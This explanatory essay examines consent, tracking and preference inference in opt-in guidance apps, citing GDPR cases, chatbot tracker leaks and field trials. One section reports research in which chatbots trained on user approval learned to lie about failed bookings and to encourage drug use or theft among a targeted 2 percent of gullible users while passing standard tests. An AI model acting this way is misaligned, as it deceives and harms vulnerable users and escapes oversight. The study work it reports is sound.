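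BEUC argues that Google's sign-up failed on every point. Users weren't informed, because they couldn't tell what the settings did. According to another internal Google document, terms like "web & app activity" "mean zero to a user". Their consent wasn't specific, because one switch covered both convenience and advertising. It wasn't freely given, because Google let users turn everything on, but not off, in one step. It also wasn't easy to withdraw. A user who had switched on three settings with one click had to pause each one separately and get past warnings about losing features. Pausing a setting also didn't delete the data Google had already saved.

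These are one side's arguments, and Google did let people change the settings later and promised a reminder after a couple of weeks. But CNIL, the French data protection authority, has since reached a similar view of Google's sign-up in a different case. CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025) announced a fine of 325 million euros, partly for placing cookies without valid consent when French users created accounts. (A cookie is a small file that lets a website or its partners recognise a browser.) According to CPO Magazine, CNIL also found that Google had influenced users to choose personalised over generic advertising, and hadn't clearly told them that cookies were a condition of using its services.

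The regulation governs the processing of data, so its consent rules apply more readily to a company's purposes than to its tactics. A company offering guidance could state the purpose "helping you save" quite specifically, and Carol might still not know that it would write to her when she felt low.

### How much a click reveals

Small changes to a consent screen can affect whether people agree. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment in which 40 people saw different cookie banners while browsing. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the effects were large for such minor changes, which presumably didn't alter the participants' views on privacy.

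Users often keep default settings out of habit, which is a problem for anyone who treats a click as proof of what the user wants, including critics of tracking. If a company left every setting off by default, many users would never change them, and some would miss features they'd have liked. The case for "off" is that the user loses only a service she never asked for, and she can still ask for it. If the default is "on", the company may have used her data for months before she finds the setting.

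Clicking "reject" doesn't always work either. TechSpot reports that a webXray audit found 55 percent of sampled websites set cookies after users had declined them. In 78 percent of cases, the consent banner did nothing to enforce the user's choice.

### Nine chat services

People tell chatbots things they would hesitate to type into a search box, so it matters more whether refusing tracking works there. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, examines nine AI chat services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method. In Spain in May 2026, the researchers asked each service questions that a person with a medical condition might ask, and recorded what the website or app sent to other companies. They repeated this with guest, free and paid accounts, and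 after accepting, rejecting or ignoring the cookie banner.

Every service used at least one outside advertising or tracking service, with 44 outside organisations involved in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on something from the conversation, such as its web address, its title, the user's words or a screenshot. They often included an identifier that could link it to a particular person.

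A chat's title can be revealing because the assistant writes it as a summary of the conversation. MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026) cites a chat that Grok titled "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms". Companies don't always intend to share these titles. Ordinary tracking software records the title of each page a visitor opens, which does little harm when the page is called "Opening hours". *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), another study of chatbot websites, traced many leaks to such routine collection. A chat's web address can reveal more than its title, since on some services anyone with the address can open the whole conversation.

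Rejecting cookies reduced the data sent to outside companies but didn't stop it. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that trackers at four of the nine services kept collecting data after the user clicked "reject". Rijo reports that 80.8 percent of outside services stayed active, although an active service doesn't necessarily receive anything about a conversation. The same team gave more detail on four of the services in early results published in May 2026 on a web page called LeakyLM. Whatever a logged-in user chose, Claude's website sent her email address and the URL of her conversation to Intercom, which provides customer support software. According to MacSouverain, Anthropic, which makes Claude, classed Intercom's cookies as necessary, so users couldn't refuse them. Perplexity sent the same two items to Datadog, a monitoring company. Rejecting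 cookies did stop Claude from forwarding data to eleven outside platforms, most of them in advertising, and Grok from sending conversation titles to Meta and TikTok.

The accounts disagree about whether Google still receives data about Grok chats after a user refuses consent. LeakyLM lists Google Analytics as still receiving the chats' titles and addresses. MacSouverain, working from the later paper's tables, says that refusing stopped all tracking of a user's own chats on Grok's website. xAI, which runs Grok, may have changed the site between the two rounds of tests.

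Some users could not refuse. MacSouverain notes that the Android apps had no cookie banner, so accepting the terms of use turned everything on, and that Mistral's Le Chat offered no way to refuse even on the web. Cornelißen reports no clear difference between free and paid accounts.

Zahn points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that the researchers have no evidence that any recipient read the chats. Some recipients provide support or monitoring rather than advertising. The researchers also tested each combination of settings only once, because pilot runs had given the same result every time. Still, a user who clicks "reject" has refused as clearly as the screen allows, so a company that keeps sending her data needs a justification other than her consent.

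### Other people's consent

MacSouverain describes a case from the IMDEA study in which a user shares a Grok conversation and a visitor opens the link and accepts cookies. Meta and TikTok then receive the conversation's title and the user's latest question, even if the user rejected all cookies herself.

Something similar happens without any sharing, because people resemble one another. If thousands of customers let the budgeting app study their spending, the company learns how parents on a certain income spend in the week before payday. It can then make a fair guess at how a parent will spend that week, even if she has told it only her income and her children's ages. Foster's film relied on the same idea when it compared each newcomer with older records.

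The economists Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan call this a data externality, an effect of one person's data on people who had no part in the deal. In *The Economics of Social Data* (2022), they model a company that buys data from consumers and sells what it learns to businesses. A simplified calculation shows why the company can buy so cheaply. Suppose it wants to estimate a taste that a group of people share, and each person's records give an imperfect reading of it. If the company's uncertainty (the variance of its estimate) starts at 1, and each reading has an error of the same size, then

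remaining uncertainty = 1 / (1 + number of people who share their data)

The first person to sign up halves the uncertainty. After 99 people have signed up it is 0.01, and the hundredth reduces it only to about 0.0099. If Carol is the hundredth, refusing hides almost nothing about the shared taste, so she may as well accept a small discount. Everyone else is in the same position, so even if each person chooses sensibly, the company gets an accurate picture of the whole group for very little money. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan find that as the number of consumers grows large, the company can capture the full value of the information.

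Removing names from the records doesn't solve this, because the company can still learn what a group has in common. Refusing to opt in still protects information specific to Carol, such as what she writes to her assistant. Other customers' records can also help her if the app uses them to warn her about a fee they didn't expect, just as one patient's records can improve another's treatment. But opt-in consent gives people control over only their own records, and a company can often predict what they will do fairly well without those records. Someone who never opts in may avoid the guidance and still face prices or advertisements based on data about similar people.

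### Agreeing not to notice

Suppose Carol knows that she ignores reminders. She asks the app to use whatever timing and wording work best on her, and not to tell her which, because a trick stops working once she spots it. Most people would judge the martini drinker's friends more kindly if the drinker had asked them to post those articles about calories. Perhaps Carol's request excuses the app in the same way.

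Philosophers often discuss such requests using the example of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto their rocks. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. People do something similar when they hand a friend their car keys before a party. Some people with bipolar disorder write instructions for treatment that they expect to refuse during an episode. In each case, someone who is thinking clearly plans for a time when she won't be, and other people respect her by carrying out the plan. A defender of hidden guidance can say that the app respects Carol in the same way.

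Ulysses could see the ropes, though. He chose the restraint himself and knew who would use it and when. A closer comparison is a drug trial in which volunteers agree to take a pill that may be a placebo. They don't know which pill they have, but they know that this is being kept from them, why, and for how long. Similarly, a smoker who asks her husband to hide her cigarettes knows what kind of thing he will do but not the details. These cases suggest that a person can consent to influence she won't notice at the time, but it is much harder to show that anyone has done so by tapping "I agree".

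For one thing, the company may have influenced her into tapping it. Kiener has studied when nudges undermine voluntary consent, mainly in medicine. Writers on the ethics of nudging usually say that a nudge should be easy to resist, transparent, and compatible with rational thinking. Kiener uses two invented or partly invented cases to argue that these conditions don't settle whether consent is valid.

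Betty has early cervical cancer and refuses to believe it, partly because she is prejudiced against her black doctor. The doctor asks a white nurse from Betty's religious community to tell her to take the evidence seriously and then make up her own mind. The influence is hidden, Betty can't easily resist it, and it exploits her prejudice. But once she looks at the evidence she sees her mistake, and she agrees to surgery because of what she has read. Kiener considers her consent valid.

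Kiener discusses a case in which Alan publicly urges everyone to volunteer for medical research, but dreads medical procedures and has never taken part. A researcher with a grudge surprises him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan sees exactly what the researcher is doing and is experienced enough to dodge the question, but he is tired and says yes. Kiener considers this consent invalid, even though the pressure was open and Alan could have resisted it, because the researcher set a trap and used Alan's thinking for the researcher's ends.

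Kiener concludes that a nudge invalidates consent to a medical procedure if, and only if, the doctor couldn't justify it to the patient, given what she is entitled to expect of a doctor. She can expect the doctor to be worthy of her trust, to respect her own idea of a good life, and to help her decide without taking control of the decision. By this standard, an app could reasonably use a bold heading to get Carol to read about data sharing before she chooses. A button that makes "yes" quicker than "no" because the company wants her data looks more like Alan's interview. But Kiener warns that other relationships may need other principles. Customers and app companies agree less about what they owe each other than patients and doctors do.

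Even if nobody rushed her, Carol may have agreed to something too vague. "We personalise your reminders" could mean that the app sends them at eight because she reads messages on the train, or that it holds them until she sounds unhappy. If she imagined only the first, it makes little sense to say she chose the second. But describing every tactic in advance would spoil the ones that depend on surprise. The company could describe the kinds of tactic it uses, such as changes in timing and wording, and promise never to base any of them on her moods, her children or a bank's commission.

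A test from Kiener can be used to judge the cases in between. A doctor may leave an influence unmentioned if he could reveal it without giving the patient good reason to resent it. Carol would hardly mind learning about the train. She might well resent learning about the low moods, and a hidden commission would fail the test even if it led her to a good account. But the company would be the one predicting her reaction, and it has an interest in concluding that she wouldn't mind.

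Pressure can also shape the goal itself. An employee might ask an app to help her answer messages at night because her manager expects it, and someone surrounded by diet advertisements might ask for help losing weight that she doesn't need to lose. Both requests would be sincere. Philosophers use the term adaptive preferences for wants that people form by adjusting to a bad situation, and disagree about how far others should defer to them. A guidance system can also shape the preferences that are later used to defend it. If Carol raises her target to 300 pounds after a year of congratulations from the app, the app helped shape her new target. That doesn't make it a bad target, since friends and teachers change people's goals too, but her renewed consent is weaker evidence than it would be if she had first spent a few months without the messages.

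Finally, Carol may want to stop. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give away the land he will inherit but fears that he will grow selfish with age. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. When he asks years later, she has to decide whether to obey the younger man or the older one. Ulysses's case is easier, because the Sirens had clouded his judgement, the danger was deadly, and he would recover within the hour. But if Carol wants to stop because her boiler has broken, she is thinking clearly and responding to something she didn't know when she set her target. A friend could probably tell that apart from a weakness for concert tickets, but a company that earns money while she keeps saving is badly placed to judge.

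European law mostly favors the later self on consent to data use, because a user can withdraw that consent at any time. Carol could still sign a separate contract that locks her savings until December, and she would know about the lock every time she wanted the money. Hidden influence is different because she has no occasion to object to a message whose purpose she can't see. To give her a real chance to withdraw, the company would have to tell her periodically what it had been doing, for example with a monthly list of the messages it had sent and why it sent each one when it did.

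## Inferring what users want from what they do

Carol told her budgeting app that she wants to save 200 pounds a month, but not whether she would rather give up takeaways or taxis, or how many reminders she can stand. Few people would fill in a form asking these questions, so the company works out the answers, called inferred preferences, from her behaviour. If she opens messages about food prices and ignores the ones about train fares, the app sends her more about food.

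### From clicks to wants

Systems that choose what to show people mostly work by predicting engagement. For each item, they estimate how likely the user is to respond in various ways, multiply each estimate by a weight, and add up the results. The items with the highest totals appear first. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response in April 2023, including replying, reposting and staying on a tweet for two minutes.

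The weights can change which post a user sees first. X, formerly Twitter, can count a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). Suppose Carol has a 30 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and no chance of replying to it. She has a 10 percent chance of liking a rude post about politics and a 1 percent chance of replying. If a like counts 1 and a reply 27, the photo scores 0.30 and the rude post 0.37, so she sees the rude post first.

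AI assistants can also learn from behaviour. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) lists the signals they could use, such as how a user edits a draft, how she steers the conversation, and what she rates or corrects. The assistant can then condense her history into a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar users, or reread notes on her past conversations before it answers.

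All of this assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. Someone who picks tea when coffee costs the same presumably prefers tea. Economists have often trusted choices more than words, because survey answers can predict behaviour badly and people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. But people can also choose something and wish they hadn't.

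### A bowl of potato chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

Their model applies this to someone looking through a stream of items, such as videos. She has a reflective self, who knows what she wants from the visit, and an impulsive self, who reaches for the next video. Four quantities describe her situation:

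- v is the average value of an item to her reflective self, for as long as she still wants more.
- W is the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that further content still has value for her.
- p is the probability that impulse decides, in which case she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

Her visit has two phases. While she still wants more, she gains v − W from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then she has had enough, but she stays for as long as impulse keeps deciding. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

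expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user's reflective self knows about her weakness and opens the app only if the expected benefit isn't negative. This is the model's participation condition.

Suppose Carol uses a video app to find cheap recipes. A video is worth 3 to her, and the time she spends watching it is worth 1. The company tries two changes to its selection. The first adds recipes that keep their value for longer, which raises q. The second adds videos that end on a cliffhanger, which raises p.

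| Selection | p | q | Session length | Benefit to Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Better recipes | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 16 − 1 = 15 |
| More cliffhangers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

Each change lengthens her average visit from six videos to nine. The better recipes make her happier and the cliffhangers make her less happy, but the company sees only that she watches nine videos. If it adds cliffhangers until p reaches about 0.91, her visits grow to 15 videos and her benefit falls to zero. If it adds any more, she stops using the app. The company would see her engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, which fits the case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes an account.

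An appeal to impulse isn't always bad for the user, since livelier videos may be more enjoyable as well as harder to stop watching. Suppose each rise of 0.1 in p also adds 0.08 to the value of a video. Carol's benefit then rises from 10 when p is 0 to 11 when p is 0.5, and falls to 9.2 when p is 0.8, while her sessions keep getting longer. Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even without impulse, for instance if a company spreads a recipe over ten clips when one would have done. Carol stays longer because she needs the ending, but gets less from each clip.

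The company in this model wants only to make its users happy and earns nothing from longer sessions. It still chooses the cliffhangers, because it measures how much users benefit by how long they spend. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plug-in from a well-meaning third party would make the same mistake if it learned only from behaviour. So replacing a company that sells advertising with a charity wouldn't be enough to protect Carol, although a company that profits from longer sessions has an extra reason not to look for the error.

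Asking users would help. If Carol says she meant to watch five videos and the records show nine, the four extra videos imply that p is 0.8. Companies get far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where engagement is a good guide to what users want, and relying on engagement there. They warn against only minimising regret, since regret would also be zero if people never opened the app.

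The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which can unfairly discount the other self's preferences. A man who plans to spend his evenings on lectures but always ends up watching comedy may have the wrong plan. Still, the assumption suits opt-in guidance fairly well, since a stated goal normally comes from the reflective self.

### What people say they want to see

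Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said of each whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

They liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better overall than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). They liked its political choices less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks the tweets. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24.

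Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want can therefore include hearing less from their opponents. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets avoided most of this problem. The study had only about 20 tweets per person to rearrange, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

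*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a larger gap among young adults who arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Since a random order should resemble any ranking about equally, shuffling the posts would have matched these people's choices better than ranking by engagement. Unlike the feeds in the Twitter study, theirs contained about as much from across the political spectrum as the engagement feed did, perhaps because many participants were independents.

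Epstein and colleagues studied broader values, such as caring for others, tradition and security, among 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. People followed accounts whose posts roughly matched their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts conflicted with their values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study, the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

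Replies may explain part of this. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values well. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats went slightly against their values. People often reply to a post because it annoys them. If the algorithm counts the reply as a sign of interest, it shows them more annoying posts, and they reply again. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this loop directly, and their records of likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 participants.

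Companies already use some of what users say they want. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that ranking partly by survey answers can keep users coming back. Newer designs give users more say. With *Bonsai* (2025), people describe the feed they want in ordinary language, and the software builds it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) takes posts from a person's existing X feed and reorders them by a value that the person holds. The posts still reflect interests inferred from the person's engagement, but their order depends on the person's values.

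### Users who know the system is watching

People also change what they do when they know software is learning from it. Someone might skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want fifty more like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a custom-built music player. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest knew only that the researchers were studying musical taste. After a warm-up session, each person read one of three descriptions of how the software learned what people like.

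Participants who read that the system mainly counted likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read that it mainly counted listening time. They might have been trying to please the researchers, but people who expected recommendations also behaved differently from people who didn't, which is harder to explain that way. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did such things in everyday life. Some browsed in private windows or kept separate accounts for different moods.

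Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, had already worked out in theory how this affects a company's data. It can help at first, because a deliberate "like" is a clear signal. But data a company collects under one algorithm may not predict what the same person would do under another. The woman who skips a favourite song would play it to the end if she thought the company wasn't recording what she played. A company that notices this may switch to something users control less consciously, such as how long they pause over a post. Once users find out, they start scrolling faster past things they like, and each side trusts the other less.

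Guidance gives people new reasons to do this. Carol might start paying for wine in cash to avoid the app's comments. Her records would then show an unexplained rise in cash withdrawals, and the advice would get worse in the area where she most wanted help. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry recommend algorithms that give users no reason to misrepresent themselves and that guarantee them some minimum benefit. A company could move toward this by offering a choice of algorithms or a way to correct them. Carol's app might have a button that keeps a purchase in her records but stops the software from drawing conclusions from it.

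### Making a prediction come true

So far, the company has been trying to discover what a person wants and getting it wrong. It can also change what she wants or does, so that its estimate becomes right. Zuboff argued that intervening is the surest way to predict behaviour. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, put the idea in statistical terms. The error of a prediction is

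error = what the person does − what the model predicted

Statisticians normally reduce prediction error by using more data or a better model, and they treat the person's behaviour as fixed. A company that controls what people see can instead push their behaviour toward the prediction. Suppose a model predicts that Carol will spend 60 pounds on takeaways this month, when she would have spent 40 if left alone. If the company shows her vouchers until she spends 58, the error shrinks from 20 pounds to 2, but the model is no better and Carol has spent 18 pounds more than she otherwise would have.

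Business customers who buy such predictions can also lose out. In one of Shmueli and Tafti's examples, the maker of a stress-reduction app buys predictions of which people are at high risk so that it can help them. The platform selling the predictions looks accurate if those people become badly stressed. A company that judged a savings app by the accuracy of its forecasts would have a similar problem, because correctly predicting that Carol would fail would score as well as correctly predicting that she would succeed.

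Shmueli and Tafti analyse what could happen and don't offer evidence that any company does this. They consider the possibility partly because nobody would have to plan it. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions and repeats the ones that score well, so it can learn to push people toward the forecast if doing so improves the score.

### Preferences that an AI can influence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should aim for when it can affect what its user wants. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, calming her worries about her health might work better than encouraging her to eat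 well. Alice would then be content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. The first showing scores −100 because Bob isn't yet a believer when he judges it, and each later showing scores +100 because he is. The total is positive from the third showing on, so the system has an incentive to convert him. Systems that add up engagement as it happens have this incentive, because each click comes from the person as he is at that moment.

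Having the system plan less far ahead would reduce its incentive to convert Bob, since the gains from converting him come later. But optimising only for the next click favours clickbait, which attracts attention at first but erodes trust over time. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid that. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time span removes every incentive to influence people. They then compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

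| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please, as with Bob |
| The user's at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection if it wins her over by then |
| The user's at the start | It holds her to views that she would have outgrown |
| The ones she would have had without the system | It can't help her form better ones, and may still push her |
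| The user's at each moment, with a ban on changing her preferences | It may be able to do little or nothing |
| The user's at the next moment only | It favours clickbait and plans badly |
| One that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
| Every one she could come to have, each compared with having no system | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

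Opt-in guidance in its simplest form follows the third answer. Carol states a goal, and the app holds her to it. The app can still have a reason to change her, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry, changing what he wants, and would then keep him there.

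### Targeting two users in a hundred

These examples are deliberately simple. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained real chatbots on approval from simulated users. They mostly used a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been safety-trained. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation positively or negatively. They then retrained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated this several times.

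In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot told them this, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked to the chatbot about a harmful habit as they might to a therapist. They gave good ratings when it encouraged the habit, so it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

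Real users wouldn't all reward such answers, so in a further test only 2 percent of the simulated users did. Each user had a short description, and the descriptions of the 2 percent suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. Williams and colleagues got similar results when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. No seller had paid for this, and nobody had told the chatbot to look for susceptible people. It learned to treat them differently because doing so earned more approval.

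The problem was hard to fix and hard to detect. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75 percent of it. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2 percent of users. When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer.

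The experiments used simulated users, some of them designed to reward bad advice, so the results can't show how often this happens with real people. They do suggest that maximising approval is dangerous if even a few people approve of what harms them. The effect also appeared in other models, including one with more than three times as many parameters.

Gârbacea argues that assistants should still learn each user's preferences, because a system trained on everyone's average suits nobody well. She accepts that this could lock people into their current values or help a system manipulate them, and proposes safety limits that apply to all users whatever they prefer. The 2 percent result suggests that such limits are necessary, and that a company has to test them on the users most likely to reward bad advice, because a good average can hide the harm.

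### Judging guidance that changes the goal

If the app helped to raise Carol's savings target, her approval of the new target is weak evidence that the guidance was good for her. Bob would also approve of his new beliefs once he accepted the conspiracy theories. A system that selects whatever produces approval will tend to get it whether or not the change was good, so the company can't judge the change by her approval. Using the new target to justify the guidance is also circular, because the guidance helped to set that target.

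The new goal could still be a good one, but the case for it needs support from something that the guidance didn't produce.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. A company can't observe this for Carol, but it can estimate it for a group. It could ask people who opt in whether they would accept a delay, and start the guidance three months late for a random tenth of those who agree. After the three months, it would ask everyone how much they want to save. If the guided users' targets had risen and the others' hadn't, the guidance probably caused the rise. The company could also record Carol's goal in her own words on the first day, and ask about it again after a month without prompts.

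The comparison shows that the goal moved, and somebody still has to decide if the move was acceptable. The last answer in the table offers a strict test, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. Guidance passes if, for every set of preferences that the user could come to have,

expected value with the guidance ≥ expected value without it

Converting Bob fails the test, because Bob as he is now would much rather have no system at all. A reminder that Carol can switch off with one tap has a good chance of passing. It is useful to her while she wants to save, and if she later comes to prefer concerts, she loses almost nothing by switching it off. A message that makes her feel guilty about concerts would probably fail, even if it changed her so that she was grateful for it.

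The test is often too strict. Many useful kinds of help would annoy some possible version of a person, and in those cases only doing nothing passes. A company could use a weaker form of the test that allows gentle, easily reversed prompts. Before doing anything that might change Carol's goal, the company would stop the prompts for a month and then ask her to agree again. Even during that month, her bank, her friends and many advertisers would still be telling her what to do with the money.

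## Whether guidance toward a chosen goal works

Even if the company behind Carol's budgeting app gets her consent properly and checks now and then that she still wants to save 200 pounds a month, she could finish the year no better off than without the app. Researchers have tested this kind of help in field experiments on phone use, saving and exercise. Much of it works, but the effects are mostly modest, and many participants had volunteered for help.

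### Planning for a weak moment

Economists often explain the need for such help by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a night out is worth 80 to Carol, and having the money in December would be worth 100. A week beforehand, she would rather save. On the night itself, she cuts the value of anything in the future by, say, 30 percent:

value of going out = 80

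value of saving = 0.7 × 100 = 70

So she goes out, and by the weekend she wishes she hadn't. If she knows this about herself, she has a reason to accept a restriction in advance, but she won't see the point of one if she expects to stick to her plan.

Guidance lets Carol make the decision earlier, when she states her goal and agrees to what the app will do. The app then acts when she is about to slip. A default could move the 200 pounds on payday, before she can spend it. A limit could block restaurant payments after the first 60 pounds in a week, and a reminder could arrive on Friday afternoon if she is close to that limit. She could also agree to a stake, such as losing ten pounds in any month when she misses her target. The app needs only the date she gets paid to apply the default, but it has to track her spending to send the reminder.

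### Limits on a phone

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested limits that people set for themselves. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard. A random 60 percent could use it to set a daily time limit for any app on their phone. Phone Dashboard warned them five minutes and one minute before the time ran out, and then closed the app they had limited. Some people could get more time immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest couldn't extend a limit that day.

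Over 12 weeks, people with the limit feature spent 22 minutes a day less than people without it on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, or 16 percent less. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. The effect shrank only slightly over time, so novelty probably doesn't explain it.

The researchers also offered a random quarter of participants 50 dollars for each hour they cut from their daily average over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the six apps 56 minutes a day less, a larger reduction than the limits produced. The reduction shrank to 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and to 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

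Both groups reported fewer problems such as losing sleep or staying on the phone longer than they meant to. Among people with the limits, general well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

The participants were unusual. Of 18,589 eligible people, 8,514 agreed to take part, 5,320 installed the app and finished the first survey, and 1,933 ended up in the analysis. Just before the treatments began, Allcott and colleagues warned participants that dropping out later could damage the study, and let them leave then. Only about 6 percent left after that. Commercial apps can't count on keeping so many of their users. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population in age, sex, education and income, their estimate of the self-control problem rose, but reweighting can't correct for participants' willingness to spend three months in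 a study about phone use.

The surveys also asked people how much they would ideally use each app and then encouraged them to set that as the limit. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), says that simply offering the feature would probably have had less effect. Most major platforms and devices already have such tools, but people rarely use them, partly because they are deep in the settings menus. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing also let users override a limit immediately.

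Phone Dashboard needed very little personal data. Every five seconds it checked which app was on the screen, but it didn't record what the person was looking at in it. It didn't have to infer what people wanted, because they had typed in the number of minutes themselves.

### Money that clients lock away

In the best-known savings trial, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered a new account to 710 clients of the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines. Clients couldn't withdraw their money until a date they chose or until they had saved an amount they chose. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction on withdrawals was the only difference. Nearly half of those who opened one were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a village fiesta, and a fifth were saving for education.

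After a year, clients in the group that got the offer had on average 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more in the bank than clients the bank had left alone. That is roughly 80 percent of the 500 or so pesos they had started with. The average includes people who turned the account down, and the researchers put the gain for those who opened one at about 1,700 pesos. But the 411-peso result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. The researchers also counted only money at this one bank, so some of the gain may have been cash that clients had previously kept at home.

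A marketer visited a third group of clients and urged them to save in an ordinary account. The difference in average savings between this group and the group offered the lock could be due to chance, though clients offered the lock were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all. The lock seems to have helped, but the trial doesn't show precisely how much of the gain came from it.

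Some clients probably regretted the stricter version. Sixty-two people chose to lock their money until they reached a target amount, and after a year only six had reached it. The other 56 could withdraw their deposits only by reaching the target or showing the bank proof of an emergency. Clients with a target date left their money in 109 of the 110 accounts that had come due. They may have liked the arrangement, or they may have had too little saved to justify a trip to the bank, since half of all the locked accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos, about 2 dollars.

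### Why few people tie their own hands

Only 202 of the 710 clients, or 28 percent, opened the locked account. In another Philippine trial, described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, 27 percent took up an account with fixed instalments and 42 percent one with restrictions on withdrawal. The organisation considers this high demand for people with little experience of banks, but most people still said no. The phone limits, which 78 percent of people kept, are an exception. According to Allcott and colleagues, hardly any other commitment device in the research literature has attracted so many people.

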